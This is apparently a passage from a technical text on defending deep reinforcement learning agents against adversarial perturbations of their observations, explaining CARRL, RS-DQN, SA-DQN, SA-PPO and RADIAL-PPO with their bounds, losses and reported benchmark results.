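A learned attacker looks for the perturbations that most reduce the agent's return over a whole episode. The first methods to use bounds computed only how far a perturbation could move the network's output in a single state. They then either chose a cautious action or trained the network until perturbations no longer changed its action. SA-DQN and SA-PPO, where SA stands for state-adversarial, train the network. Two earlier methods, CARRL and RS-DQN, introduced parts of the idea.

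### Cautious choices at run time: CARRL

Everett, Lütjens and How (2021), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave training alone and add a defence to a finished DQN agent. In their method, CARRL, the agent knows the perturbation budget, so it knows that the true state lies in a box around the observation $\hat s$ it has received. A relaxation gives a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that box, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound:

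$$a_{\text{CARRL}}=\arg\max_a\ \underline Q(\hat s,a),\qquad \underline Q(\hat s,a)\le\min_{|s_i-\hat s_i|\le\varepsilon_i}Q(s,a).$$

The relaxation is Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN that encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. For each action, it gives a linear function $w\cdot s+b$ that stays below the Q-value throughout the box. The agent can directly calculate this function's minimum over the box, $w\cdot\hat s+b-\sum_i\varepsilon_i|w_i|$. Each coordinate has its own budget $\varepsilon_i$, which is useful when sensors differ in precision.

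For example, suppose the agents use the small network from the earlier IBP illustration. The true observation is $x=1$, where left is the better action, but the adversary reports 1.6. An ordinary DQN agent goes right, because at 1.6 the Q-values are 1.1 for right and 1 for left. A CARRL agent with a budget of 0.6 considers every state from 1.0 to 2.2. Left is worth 1 throughout that range, but right may be worth as little as 0.5, so the agent goes left.

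CARRL also certifies a limit on how far the chosen action can fall short of the best action in the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value. In the example it is $1.7-1=0.7$, and the agent would lose exactly that much if the true state were 2.2. The certificate assumes that the network's Q-values are correct. These Q-values also come from training without an attacker, so they do not include the damage from later perturbations.

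On a cart-pole balancing task, a gradient attack with a budget of 0.075 reduced the ordinary agent's return from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. In a simulation of a robot avoiding another moving agent, CARRL reduced collisions, but the return dropped sharply once the assumed budget exceeded about 0.2. At a budget of 2.0, the robot ran away and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to loose bounds and partly to the robot's detours, which led it into states that the network had not learned about. Their attack took one gradient step and was designed for an agent following the ordinary DQN rule, so an attacker who knew about CARRL might do more damage.

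The networks in these two tests were small, with two layers of 4 and 64 units. For Pong, Everett and colleagues let the adversary shift only the ball and evaluated the network at every possible ball position, so they needed no relaxation. The experiments therefore do not show whether bounds are tight enough to guide an ordinary image-based agent.

### A student trained with bounds: RS-DQN

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the largest perturbation budget for which interval bounds could prove that an ordinary DQN agent's action would not change. In five Atari games, this budget averaged at most 0.001 of the smallest possible pixel step. To be useful, the bounds therefore had to be part of training.

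RS-DQN does this with two networks of the same design. The first, $Q$, learns from unperturbed observations with the usual DQN loss. The second, the student $S$, learns to choose the action with the highest value under $Q$, and plays the game both in training and afterwards. Fischer and colleagues separate the two because perturbing the observations $Q$ learns from can stop it from learning the game. Any defence then applies only to the student, whose task resembles image classification, with the highest-valued action under $Q$ as the correct label.

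In one version the student trains on observations altered by PGD. In the other it trains on interval bounds. Both networks split each Q-value into a state value $V(s)$ and an advantage $A(s,a)$, and only the advantage affects the choice of action. The loss is

$$\big(V_Q(s)-V_S(s)\big)^2+\lambda\,H\big(A_S(s),a^*\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_I\big([\underline A_S,\overline A_S],a^*\big),$$

where $a^*$ is the action that $Q$ prefers, $H$ is the standard classification loss and $L_I$ is its counterpart for the interval bounds. During training $\lambda$ falls from 1 towards 0 while the budget grows from 0 to 1/255, so the student first learns to play and only then to keep its actions stable.

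| Game | DQN score | RS-DQN score (interval version) | Largest provable budget for RS-DQN, in pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

These are averages over 15 games without an attack. Fischer and colleagues describe the scores as slightly lower than DQN's, which fits Freeway and Boxing but not Pong or Road Runner. Even when the average provable budget is above 1, the action may not be safe in every frame.

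### From changed actions to lost value

Neither method comes with a reason why stable actions should protect the return. Zhang and colleagues supply one. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the value of a policy without an attack and $\underline V_\pi(s)$ its value under the strongest adversary. They prove that

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\underline V_\pi(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

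$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's action probabilities with and without the perturbation. It is 0 if the perturbation doesn't change them and 1 if the agent would never take the same action in both cases.

For $\gamma=0.99$ the constant is $2(1+9{,}900)=19{,}802$ times the largest reward. The discounted return lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so an adversary cannot reduce the return by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore adds information only when the distance is below $200/19{,}802$, or about 1 per cent, in every state. If an adversary could shift a tenth of the probability in just one state, the theorem's bound on the loss would be 1,980 times the largest reward, about ten times the largest possible loss.

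The denominator is squared because the chance of having deviated grows with each step. If the adversary changes the action with probability $\delta$ at each step, the chance that the episode has left its normal course by step $t$ is at most about $t\delta$. Discounting and summing over steps then gives the square, since $\sum_t t\gamma^t=\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound treats every deviation as if it were permanent and reduced the return as much as possible, but an agent often recovers from a wrong action or loses little by it.

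The theorem is more useful as a motive for training than as a guarantee. It identifies a quantity that a network can learn to reduce, and perturbations do no harm when that quantity is zero. Zhang and colleagues add a version of it to the ordinary training loss as a penalty with weight $\kappa$. Their penalty replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits, so a low penalty no longer implies the theorem's guarantee.

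### The penalty in SA-PPO

For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The total variation distance is awkward to compute here, but it is never larger than $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. For two normal distributions with equal covariance, the divergence depends only on the means, and the penalty becomes

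$$\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

This is the squared change in the agent's mean action, relative to the variance of its actions. If a motor command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a perturbation moves its mean by 0.1, the divergence is $\frac12(0.1/0.5)^2=0.02$ and the total variation distance is at most 0.1.

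The inner maximum poses the same problem as the worst-case loss, and Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to handle it. One is to use a relaxation to compute limits on $\mu(\hat s)$, which give an upper bound on the penalty. In the simplest case, the bound uses, for each motor, whichever limit is further from the unperturbed command. Training then lowers this bound.

The alternative is to search for the worst observation by gradient steps. Plain gradient ascent from the true observation fails because the change in action is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) escapes this point by adding random noise to each step. The permitted observation it finds is not necessarily the worst one, so SA-PPO with SGLD is a form of adversarial training, even though it has the same penalty and name as the relaxation-based version.

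Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to DDPG, an algorithm that outputs a single continuous action instead of a distribution. SA-DDPG penalises the largest distance a perturbation can move that action.

### The penalty in SA-DQN

A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the total variation distance is either 0 or 1. Such a step gives gradient descent nothing to follow. SA-DQN instead penalises the lead that a rival action could gain over $a^*$, the agent's preferred action in the unperturbed state:

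$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The inner term is negative if the preferred action stays ahead under every permitted perturbation. The penalty is a hinge with margin $c$, a small positive constant, so it stops falling once that lead reaches $c$.

PGD can search for the worst observation, or a relaxation can bound the worst-case difference in Q-values, for instance by subtracting the lower bound of $Q(\cdot,a^*)$ from the highest upper bound among the other actions. In the earlier example with $x=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the true worst case is −0.3, because left always leads by at least 0.3. IBP gives $0.7-0.2=0.5$, which is too loose to rule out the adversary reversing the choice. With a margin of 0.2, the IBP penalty would therefore keep changing this network even though the exact penalty would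 not.

SA-DQN applies the penalty to the network that learns the Q-values, so it needs no student network. The drawback is that the penalty and the DQN loss both act on the same Q-values.

### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with budgets of 0.075, 0.05 and 0.075. They kept the settings that earlier work had tuned for ordinary PPO and chose only the weight $\kappa$. Each agent faced five attacks, three of them new. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack first trains a separate critic on the finished agent's play, then looks for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The third new attack combines MAD and RS. The table gives the nominal return, followed by the lowest return under any of the five attacks.

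| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, half of steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Both versions of SA-PPO did much better under attack than ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per environment, and the typical SA-PPO agent was again clearly more robust. On Humanoid, whose observations have 376 coordinates, the penalty even raised the nominal return.

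The version with SGLD had the higher return under attack in all three environments. On these tasks the benefit seems to come from penalising changes in the action, regardless of how the method computes the penalty. Both versions of SA-DDPG beat ordinary DDPG under attack on all five tasks, but the relaxation did better than SGLD on only two. One of these was balancing an inverted pendulum, where the relaxation kept the full return of 1,000 and SGLD kept 423.

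The failure of the adversarially trained PPO agents is less informative than it looks, because their training attack minimised $V(\hat s)$, the critic's value for the reported state. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is the wrong target because the environment continues from the true state, so the reported state matters only through the action it provokes. ATLA later did far better than these agents. Stronger attacks such as PA-AD also lowered the figures for SA-PPO.

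### Results on Atari

For SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on four games for 6 million frames and attacked every frame with PGD at a budget of 1/255. They also used the relaxation to calculate the share of actions that could be certified as unchangeable. Each cell below gives the nominal score, then the score under attack. The RoadRunner scores for ordinary DQN come from a later test by Oikarinen and colleagues.

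| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 | 34.0 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 | 43,390 / 0 |
| DQN, half of frames attacked | 10 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DQN, relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Certified actions, SA-DQN with relaxation | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

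On the Atari games, the relaxation clearly did better than PGD training. Its agents lost almost none of their score under attack, and a 50-step PGD attack did no more damage than a 10-step one. The agents trained with PGD lost about 30 per cent of their score on Freeway and 40 per cent on RoadRunner, and the relaxation could not certify any of their actions in any game. The results probably differ from those on the robots because the input is larger. An Atari observation has 28,224 pixel values, so a gradient search is much more likely to miss the worst case.

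Zhang and colleagues also report higher scores than RS-DQN in most games, but the comparison is uneven. They cite figures for the version of RS-DQN trained with PGD, not the one trained with interval bounds. Fischer and colleagues also trained for only 4 million frames. Much of the gap existed before either team added a defence, since Fischer and colleagues' ordinary DQN agent scored 222 on Bank Heist and Zhang and colleagues' scored 1,308.

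In Pong, the certificates also guarantee the return of each episode in which every frame is certified. If no permitted perturbation can change the first action, the game reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, and the same argument applies to every later frame. A single uncertified frame removes the guarantee, because the game may then continue from an unchecked state. In RoadRunner, more than half of the frames were uncertified, and SA-DQN scored 0 when Oikarinen and colleagues followed the lowest-valued action that the bounds allowed at each step. Some of those actions may be impossible to provoke in practice, but the certificates cannot rule them out. Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to certify the return for most tasks because the environments are too complex.

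### Small changes with large consequences

SA-PPO's penalty depends on how much the action changes, regardless of the consequences. Steering a car slightly to the left is harmless in an empty field but may be fatal on a narrow bridge. Both changes add the same amount to the penalty, so training discourages them equally. As Everett and colleagues point out, classification usually treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but in reinforcement learning some wrong actions are far worse than others.

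Results from the MAD and RS attacks support this objection, because they suggest that the size of a change in action is a poor guide to the harm it does. On Hopper, the relaxation-trained SA-PPO agent's score fell from 3,704 to 3,443 under the MAD attack, which is designed to change the action as much as possible. At the same budget, it fell to 1,236 under the RS attack, which is designed to produce the most harmful action. On Walker2d, the scores were 4,343 under MAD and 2,168 under RS.

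Penalizing changes in the action can also discourage reactions the agent needs. Suppose the car is heading almost straight for an obstacle, and should steer hard left if it is slightly left of the obstacle's centre and hard right if it is slightly right. A policy whose action changes only gradually with the observation will steer straight ahead in between and hit the obstacle.

The penalty has the advantage of not depending on value estimates, which may be wrong in the unfamiliar states an adversary leads the agent into. If perturbations cannot change the agent's action in any state, an adversary cannot lower the return. But when some change remains possible, the penalty does not prioritize the states where it would do the most harm.

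### The fixed margin

SA-DQN has a related problem with actions of nearly equal value. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that if two actions are about equally good, it does not matter if a perturbation makes the agent switch between them. But SA-DQN's hinge pushes the leading action's value at least $c$ above the others in every state. Suppose two actions are worth 10.0 and 9.9, and $c = 0.5$. The DQN loss pulls the estimates towards these values, while the penalty pushes them apart, perhaps to 10.2 and 9.7. The inflated estimate then enters the regression target of the preceding state through $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, so the error can spread. The penalty also favours whichever action currently has the highest estimate, which may entrench an early mistake.

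A relaxation gives bounds wider than the true range of Q-values, which makes the requirement stricter. The penalty stops falling only once the preferred action's true lead reaches $c$ plus the excess width.

Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, fits this account. Waiting a moment longer often lowers the return only slightly, so many of the actions probably have similar values. SA-DQN with relaxation scored 30.0 in each of 50 episodes without an attack, compared with 34.0 for ordinary DQN, although all its actions were certified. The PGD version, which uses the same kind of hinge, scored 33.9, so a fixed margin does not lower the score on its own. Loose bounds alone do not explain the loss either, since RADIAL's DQN version scored 33.2 when trained on IBP bounds with a margin proportional to the gap between the Q-values. The loss may come from combining a fixed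 margin with loose bounds, but the methods differ in other ways too, and results from one game are not enough to separate the causes.

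## Bounding the training loss from above: RADIAL with PPO

SA-PPO penalises a change in the agent's action according to its size, regardless of how much the change would reduce the return. RADIAL instead computes an upper bound on how high a perturbation could push the loss that the agent's ordinary algorithm minimises. Oikarinen and colleagues released a first version in 2020 and published the method at NeurIPS in 2021, with variants for DQN, A3C and PPO. The PPO variant uses a strict upper bound. Because PPO's loss weights each action by its advantage, the bound partly accounts for how much a changed action would reduce the return.

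### A mixture of two losses

All variants of RADIAL minimise the same kind of mixture:

$$L(\theta,\varepsilon)=\kappa\,L_{\text{nom}}(\theta)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\varepsilon).$$

The nominal loss $L_{\text{nom}}$ is the algorithm's usual loss on unperturbed observations. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is computed from bounds on the network's output over the whole box of permitted observations, which requires no attack. The weight $\kappa$ ranges from 0, where the agent trains only on the adversarial loss, to 1, where it trains only on the nominal loss. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues set $\kappa=0.5$ throughout, and on the video games they did not try other values.

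In *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) distinguish methods that add adversarial loss terms to an expected-value objective from "maximin" methods, which maximise the minimum value. RADIAL is of the first kind. Half of its training signal is the usual loss on ordinary play, and the other half is an adversarial loss on the same play.

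Oikarinen and colleagues propose two designs for $L_{\text{adv}}$. One is a strict upper bound on the standard loss. As *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) states the requirement, no permitted perturbation can raise that loss above $L_{\text{adv}}$. The other design penalises overlap between the bounds of different actions, and it did better on Atari. But it needs a separate output for each action, and a network that controls a robot's motors outputs only a mean command for each motor. RADIAL-PPO therefore uses the strict bound.

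### The worst probability for the action taken

In PPO's loss, a perturbed observation matters only through the probability that the new policy gives to the action the agent took. PPO records the old policy's probability and estimates the advantage $A$ before the update begins, so both are constants. A relaxation supplies a lower limit $\underline\pi$ and an upper limit $\overline\pi$ on the new probability, and RADIAL uses whichever of them makes the loss larger:

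$$\pi_{\text{worst}}=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a\mid s,\varepsilon)&\text{if }A\ge0,\\ \overline\pi(a\mid s,\varepsilon)&\text{if }A<0,\end{cases}\qquad \rho_w=\frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}}{\pi(a\mid s;\theta_{\text{old}})},$$

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\min\big(\rho_w A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_w,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\big)\Big].$$

An adversary does the most harm by making the agent less likely to repeat an action that turned out better than average and more likely to repeat one that turned out worse.

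Simplifying the clipped expression shows that this bounds the loss. For $A\ge0$, the loss on one sample is $-A\min(\rho,1+\eta)$, which never increases as $\rho$ grows, so the lowest probability in the interval gives the highest loss. For $A<0$, the loss is $|A|\max(\rho,1-\eta)$, which never decreases as $\rho$ grows, so the highest probability gives the highest loss. In both cases, RADIAL uses the largest loss in the interval. The interval contains every probability that a permitted observation can produce, so no permitted observation can give a larger loss.

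The bound on the loss holds for each sample, so it also holds for the average over a batch. For a single sample, clipping does not loosen the bound, so exact limits on the probability would give an exact bound on the loss.

Suppose the clipping parameter $\eta$ is 0.2, the old and new policies both give an action a probability of 0.5, and perturbations can move the new probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

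| | Advantage +2 | Advantage −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal loss | −2 | 2 |
| Probability used in the bound | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ratio to the old probability | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unclipped term | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Clipped term | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| Adversarial loss | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Mixed loss, κ = 0.5 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

In both columns, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the loss rises from −2 to −1.2 in the first and from 2 to 2.8 in the second. Each increase is 0.8, the size of the advantage (2) times the change in the ratio (0.4). With an advantage of 0.1, the same change in the ratio would raise the loss by only 0.04.

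The mixed loss is not an upper bound. In the first column it is −1.6, although an adversary may be able to raise the loss to −1.2. The bound is only one part of the objective, so training can lower the total by improving performance without an adversary while the worst case stays the same.

### Limits on probabilities and on continuous actions

Interval bound propagation gives limits on the network's raw outputs, and RADIAL has to turn these into limits on a probability. When the actions are discrete, the network gives each one a score $z$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The lowest probability of an action combines its own lowest score with the highest scores of all its rivals:

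$$\underline\pi(a\mid s,\varepsilon)=\frac{e^{\underline z_a}}{e^{\underline z_a}+\sum_{y\ne a}e^{\overline z_y}}.$$

The upper limit on an action's probability does the reverse, combining that action's highest score with the other actions' lowest scores. If two actions both have a score of 0 and a perturbation can move each score by about 0.42 in either direction, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7, as in the table. There may be no single observation that lowers one score and raises the other by the full amount, so this step can add to the looseness already in the intervals.

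A robot's motor commands come from a normal distribution, here with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for motor $i$. The "probability" in the loss is then the density at the command $a$ that the agent actually gave:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\mu_i(s))^2}{\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

The relaxation bounds each mean between $\underline\mu_i$ and $\overline\mu_i$. The density is lowest when every mean is at the bound farther from $a_i$. It is highest when every mean is as close to $a_i$ as its interval allows, or equal to $a_i$ if the interval contains it.

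Suppose one motor's command has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent drew 0.3. If perturbations can move the mean between −0.1 and 0.1, the density at 0.3 can fall to 0.87 times its nominal value or rise to 1.11 times. For an advantage of +2 and an unchanged policy, the lower factor raises the loss from −2 to about −1.74. The factors for separate motors multiply, so the lower factor for six such motors is about 0.43. This assumes that one perturbation can push all six means in their worst directions at once. If it cannot, the bound becomes looser as the number of motors grows.

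### Raising the budget during training

At $\varepsilon=0$ the lower and upper limits coincide, so the adversarial loss equals the nominal PPO loss. The two losses differ only as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows, so the bound can be introduced gradually during training.

Starting at the full budget could cause trouble because an ordinary network has very wide intervals. For an action with a positive advantage, the lower limit on its probability would be close to 0, so the loss would also be close to 0 and small changes to the weights would barely affect it. For an action with a negative advantage, the upper limit would be close to 1, and PPO's clipping doesn't cap the loss in this case. If the old policy gave such an action a probability of 0.05 and its advantage was −2, the ratio could reach 20 and the loss 40. A few such actions would dominate the update.

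On the video games, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore began with 2.5 million steps of ordinary PPO, followed by 22.5 million steps with the mixed loss. In the second phase, $\varepsilon$ starts at $10^{-10}$, grows exponentially, moves smoothly into linear growth, and then stays at 1/255. On the robots, they used about 1 million ordinary steps and 3 million robust ones, with a similar schedule. They also tried applying the mixed loss to an agent that had already finished ordinary training, as they did on Atari. On the video games, this gave similar results but took more computation in total than training from scratch.

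The adversarial loss also weakens PPO's usual restraint on large updates. In the example with the positive advantage, the nominal loss stops falling once the new probability reaches 0.6, which is 1.2 times the old one. The adversarial loss keeps falling until the interval's lower limit reaches 0.6. If the interval keeps its width, the actual probability is then about 0.8, or 1.6 times the old one. Training can also raise the lower limit to 0.6 by narrowing the interval, which the method is meant to encourage, but the loss doesn't require this.

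### Which mistakes count

Weighting by the advantage partly addresses the objection to SA-PPO. When all actions lead to much the same result, as when a car steers slightly left or right in an empty field, the advantages are near zero and the bound hardly penalises a change in the action. The same change in probability is penalised more when the choice of action matters.

However, the weight depends on which action the agent took, so the signal is uneven. In the earlier bridge example, the right action earned 10 and the wrong one 0. Suppose the agent chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a perturbation could raise the probability of the wrong action from 0.01 to 0.3. The value of the state is 9.9, so the right action has an advantage of only 0.1 and the wrong one has an advantage of −9.9.

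In 99 of 100 visits, the agent takes the right action and the bound adds about 0.03 to the loss. In the remaining visit, it takes the wrong action, the ratio rises from 1 to 30, and the bound adds about 287. The average over all visits is 2.9. The perturbation would reduce the agent's reward at that point by the same amount, because it shifts a probability of 0.29 from an action worth 10 to one worth nothing.

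If the advantages are accurate, the loss gives this danger the correct weight on average, but almost all of that weight comes from one visit in a hundred. A small batch may contain no such visit, and the next may contain one that outweighs the rest of the batch. The problem grows as the agent improves, because it makes the mistake less often. SA-PPO's penalty ignores how harmful the mistake is, but every visit to the state contributes to it equally.

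### Why a bound on the loss does not bound the return

PPO lowers its loss to raise the return, but the loss measures improvement over the old policy, so an upper bound on the loss does not give a lower bound on the return. This is true even without an adversary. Advantages measure how an action compares with the policy's own average, so the expected loss is zero for good and bad agents alike at the start of each update, when the new and old policies are identical.

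A more useful question is whether the loss at least bounds how much return a perturbation can take away. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the exact amount. If $J$ is the agent's nominal discounted return and $J_\nu$ its return against an adversary $\nu$, then

$$J_\nu-J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{play under attack}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_a\pi(a\mid\nu(s_t))\,A(s_t,a)\Big].$$

The inner sum over actions closely resembles what RADIAL bounds. It weights each action's nominal advantage by the probability that the agent takes that action given the perturbed observation. The outer average runs over the states that the agent reaches under attack, whereas RADIAL uses states from the old policy's play without perturbations.

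A reversed form of the identity does use states from unperturbed play, but its advantages must include the effect of all later attacks. RADIAL combines states from unperturbed play with nominal advantages, which neither form of the identity justifies. This combination is a good approximation when the adversary can rarely change an action, because play under attack then stays close to unperturbed play. It can fail badly when one changed action leads to states that unperturbed play does not reach.

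For example, suppose a car at a junction can take a main road for a return of 10 or a side road for a return of 9. The side road runs along a cliff, where one wrong turn reduces the return to 0. The car's policy nearly always takes the main road, on which no perturbation can do any harm. At the junction, the side road has a nominal advantage of about −1, which assumes that the car would drive the side road without interference. The bound therefore treats a forced change of road as a loss of 1, but an adversary that forces the change and then attacks again at the cliff reduces the return from 10 to 0. Training does little to protect the decision at the cliff, because the batch contains hardly any states from the side road.

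Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* to several methods that bound each step separately, including RADIAL. They argue that an action that looks safe now can lead to a state in which later attacks do far more damage. In their example, two policies both bring an agent home when nobody interferes, but one route passes close to a bomb. Limiting how far a perturbation can change each action doesn't make that route safe, because even a small deviation may hit the bomb.

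Oikarinen and colleagues do not claim a guarantee of this kind. They avoid the name "certified defence" because the training gives no certificates for unseen data. This limitation matters more for an agent than for a classifier, because an adversary has some control over which states come next and so can lead the agent to states that training never covered. Computing new bounds at such a state could still show which actions a perturbation can provoke there. To judge what happens over an episode, Oikarinen and colleagues use a separate procedure after training, which follows the most harmful actions that the bounds permit.

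### Results on simulated robots

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On Walker2d with a perturbation budget of 0.15, ordinary PPO scored 670 under attack, SA-PPO 3,652 and RADIAL-PPO 3,895. Both robust methods scored more than five times as high as ordinary PPO, but RADIAL-PPO beat SA-PPO by only about 7 per cent. RADIAL-PPO did not score highest on HalfCheetah.

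RADIAL-PPO also trained for longer, about 4.1 million steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO for 2 million on the same three robots. Liang and colleagues report that RADIAL-PPO needs twice as many steps as their own method to converge on these robots. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, longer training did not protect ordinary PPO from strong attacks, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between 670 and 3,895, but it could easily explain the 243-point lead over SA-PPO.

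RADIAL-PPO trained faster than the number of steps suggests. Training one agent took about an hour and a half on an ordinary desktop processor, roughly two thirds of the time SA-PPO needed. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to RADIAL-PPO's use of IBP, which takes less computation than the CROWN-IBP bounds used by SA-PPO.

The attack in the Walker2d comparison was probably far from the worst case. The score under it was 3,652, whereas other attacks with a third of the budget brought SA-PPO agents on this robot below 3,000, although the agents were not necessarily the same.

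Oikarinen and colleagues also tried an attack that looks several steps ahead, which is more relevant to the gap between loss and return. They first trained a model to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. The attack uses this model to simulate three steps without perturbation, then searches for a perturbation that takes the robot as far as possible from where it would have been. The table compares this attack with the MAD attack, both with a budget of 0.075.

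| RADIAL-PPO agent | No attack | MAD attack | Three-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,252 | 4,475 | 4,350 |
| Hopper | 3,738 | 3,252 | 3,439 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,383 |

The agents kept at least 83 per cent of their return in every case, and looking ahead made the attack little stronger. Oikarinen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say its main weakness is that the attack is designed to move the robot off course, while a more realistic one would be designed to make it fail. A walking robot can stray far from its planned path without falling over. The MAD attack has a similar flaw, because it is designed to find the largest change in the action rather than the most harmful one, so RADIAL's figures in the table may also overstate its worst-case return.

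Liang and colleagues later ran harder tests on these three robots and on Ant, using two learned attackers, one of them PA-AD. They compared RADIAL-PPO with their own method, WocaR-PPO, which estimates the long-run value under attack. WocaR-PPO often had the highest return after training converged, and did especially well against PA-AD. They conclude that in continuous control, methods that only keep the network's outputs stable may not reliably improve the worst case. They count RADIAL among these methods, although its PPO loss accounts for the advantage of an action.

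### Results on procedurally generated games

The second set of PPO experiments used ProcGen, a collection of video games that generate a new level from each random seed. Researchers train an agent on a limited set of levels, then test it on unseen ones. This is a useful test for RADIAL because the bound on the loss only covers states from training. If the agent had become stable only on those states, its robustness should disappear on new levels.

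Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on Fruitbot, Coinrun and Jumper. In Fruitbot, the player collects fruit and avoids other objects. In Coinrun and Jumper, the player earns 10 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, so an average score of 8 means it succeeded in about 80 per cent of games. They trained the agents with budgets of up to 1/255 and tested them against PGD with budgets of up to 5/255.

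On unseen levels of Fruitbot under a 5/255 attack, ordinary PPO scored 8.5 and RADIAL-PPO scored 25.8 when the agents always took their most probable action. The next table shows the same agents' scores when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, as PPO agents do in training. Each entry gives the scores without an attack, at 1/255 and at 5/255, averaged over 1,000 games.

| Game and levels | Ordinary PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
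|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot, training | 28.1 / 23.9 / 8.6 | 24.6 / 24.6 / 24.2 |
| Fruitbot, unseen | 24.6 / 20.1 / 7.4 | 22.2 / 22.1 / 21.8 |
| Coinrun, training | 9.3 / 8.2 / 6.4 | 8.0 / 7.9 / 7.9 |
| Coinrun, unseen | 8.0 / 7.1 / 5.6 | 7.1 / 7.2 / 6.9 |
| Jumper, training | 8.9 / 8.4 / 5.4 | 8.1 / 8.2 / 8.2 |
| Jumper, unseen | 5.8 / 5.9 / 4.6 | 5.5 / 5.6 / 5.5 |

The robustness carried over to new levels. On unseen Fruitbot levels, the ordinary agent lost 70 per cent of its score at the largest perturbation budget, while RADIAL-PPO lost less than 2 per cent. RADIAL-PPO also remained robust at five times the budget it had trained for, although its training loss gave no bound there.

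RADIAL-PPO's robustness came with a lower nominal score. On the training levels, it scored 14 per cent lower than ordinary PPO on Coinrun and 9 per cent lower on Jumper, and it also scored lower on both with deterministic play. On unseen Jumper levels, the nominal difference is small enough to be chance. At 1/255, the perturbation budget RADIAL-PPO had trained for, ordinary PPO scored slightly higher on Coinrun's training levels and about the same on its unseen levels. RADIAL-PPO's benefit on Coinrun only became clear at larger budgets.

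Oikarinen and colleagues also varied the number of Fruitbot training levels, up to 200. RADIAL-PPO's nominal score on unseen levels was competitive with that of ordinary PPO except when the agents trained on only 10 levels. Training a RADIAL agent took about 8 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4 for an ordinary agent.

These 2021 results do not show how RADIAL-PPO would fare in ProcGen games against an attacker that plans ahead, because the tests there used only PGD attacks.

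## Penalising overlap between action values: RADIAL with DQN and A3C

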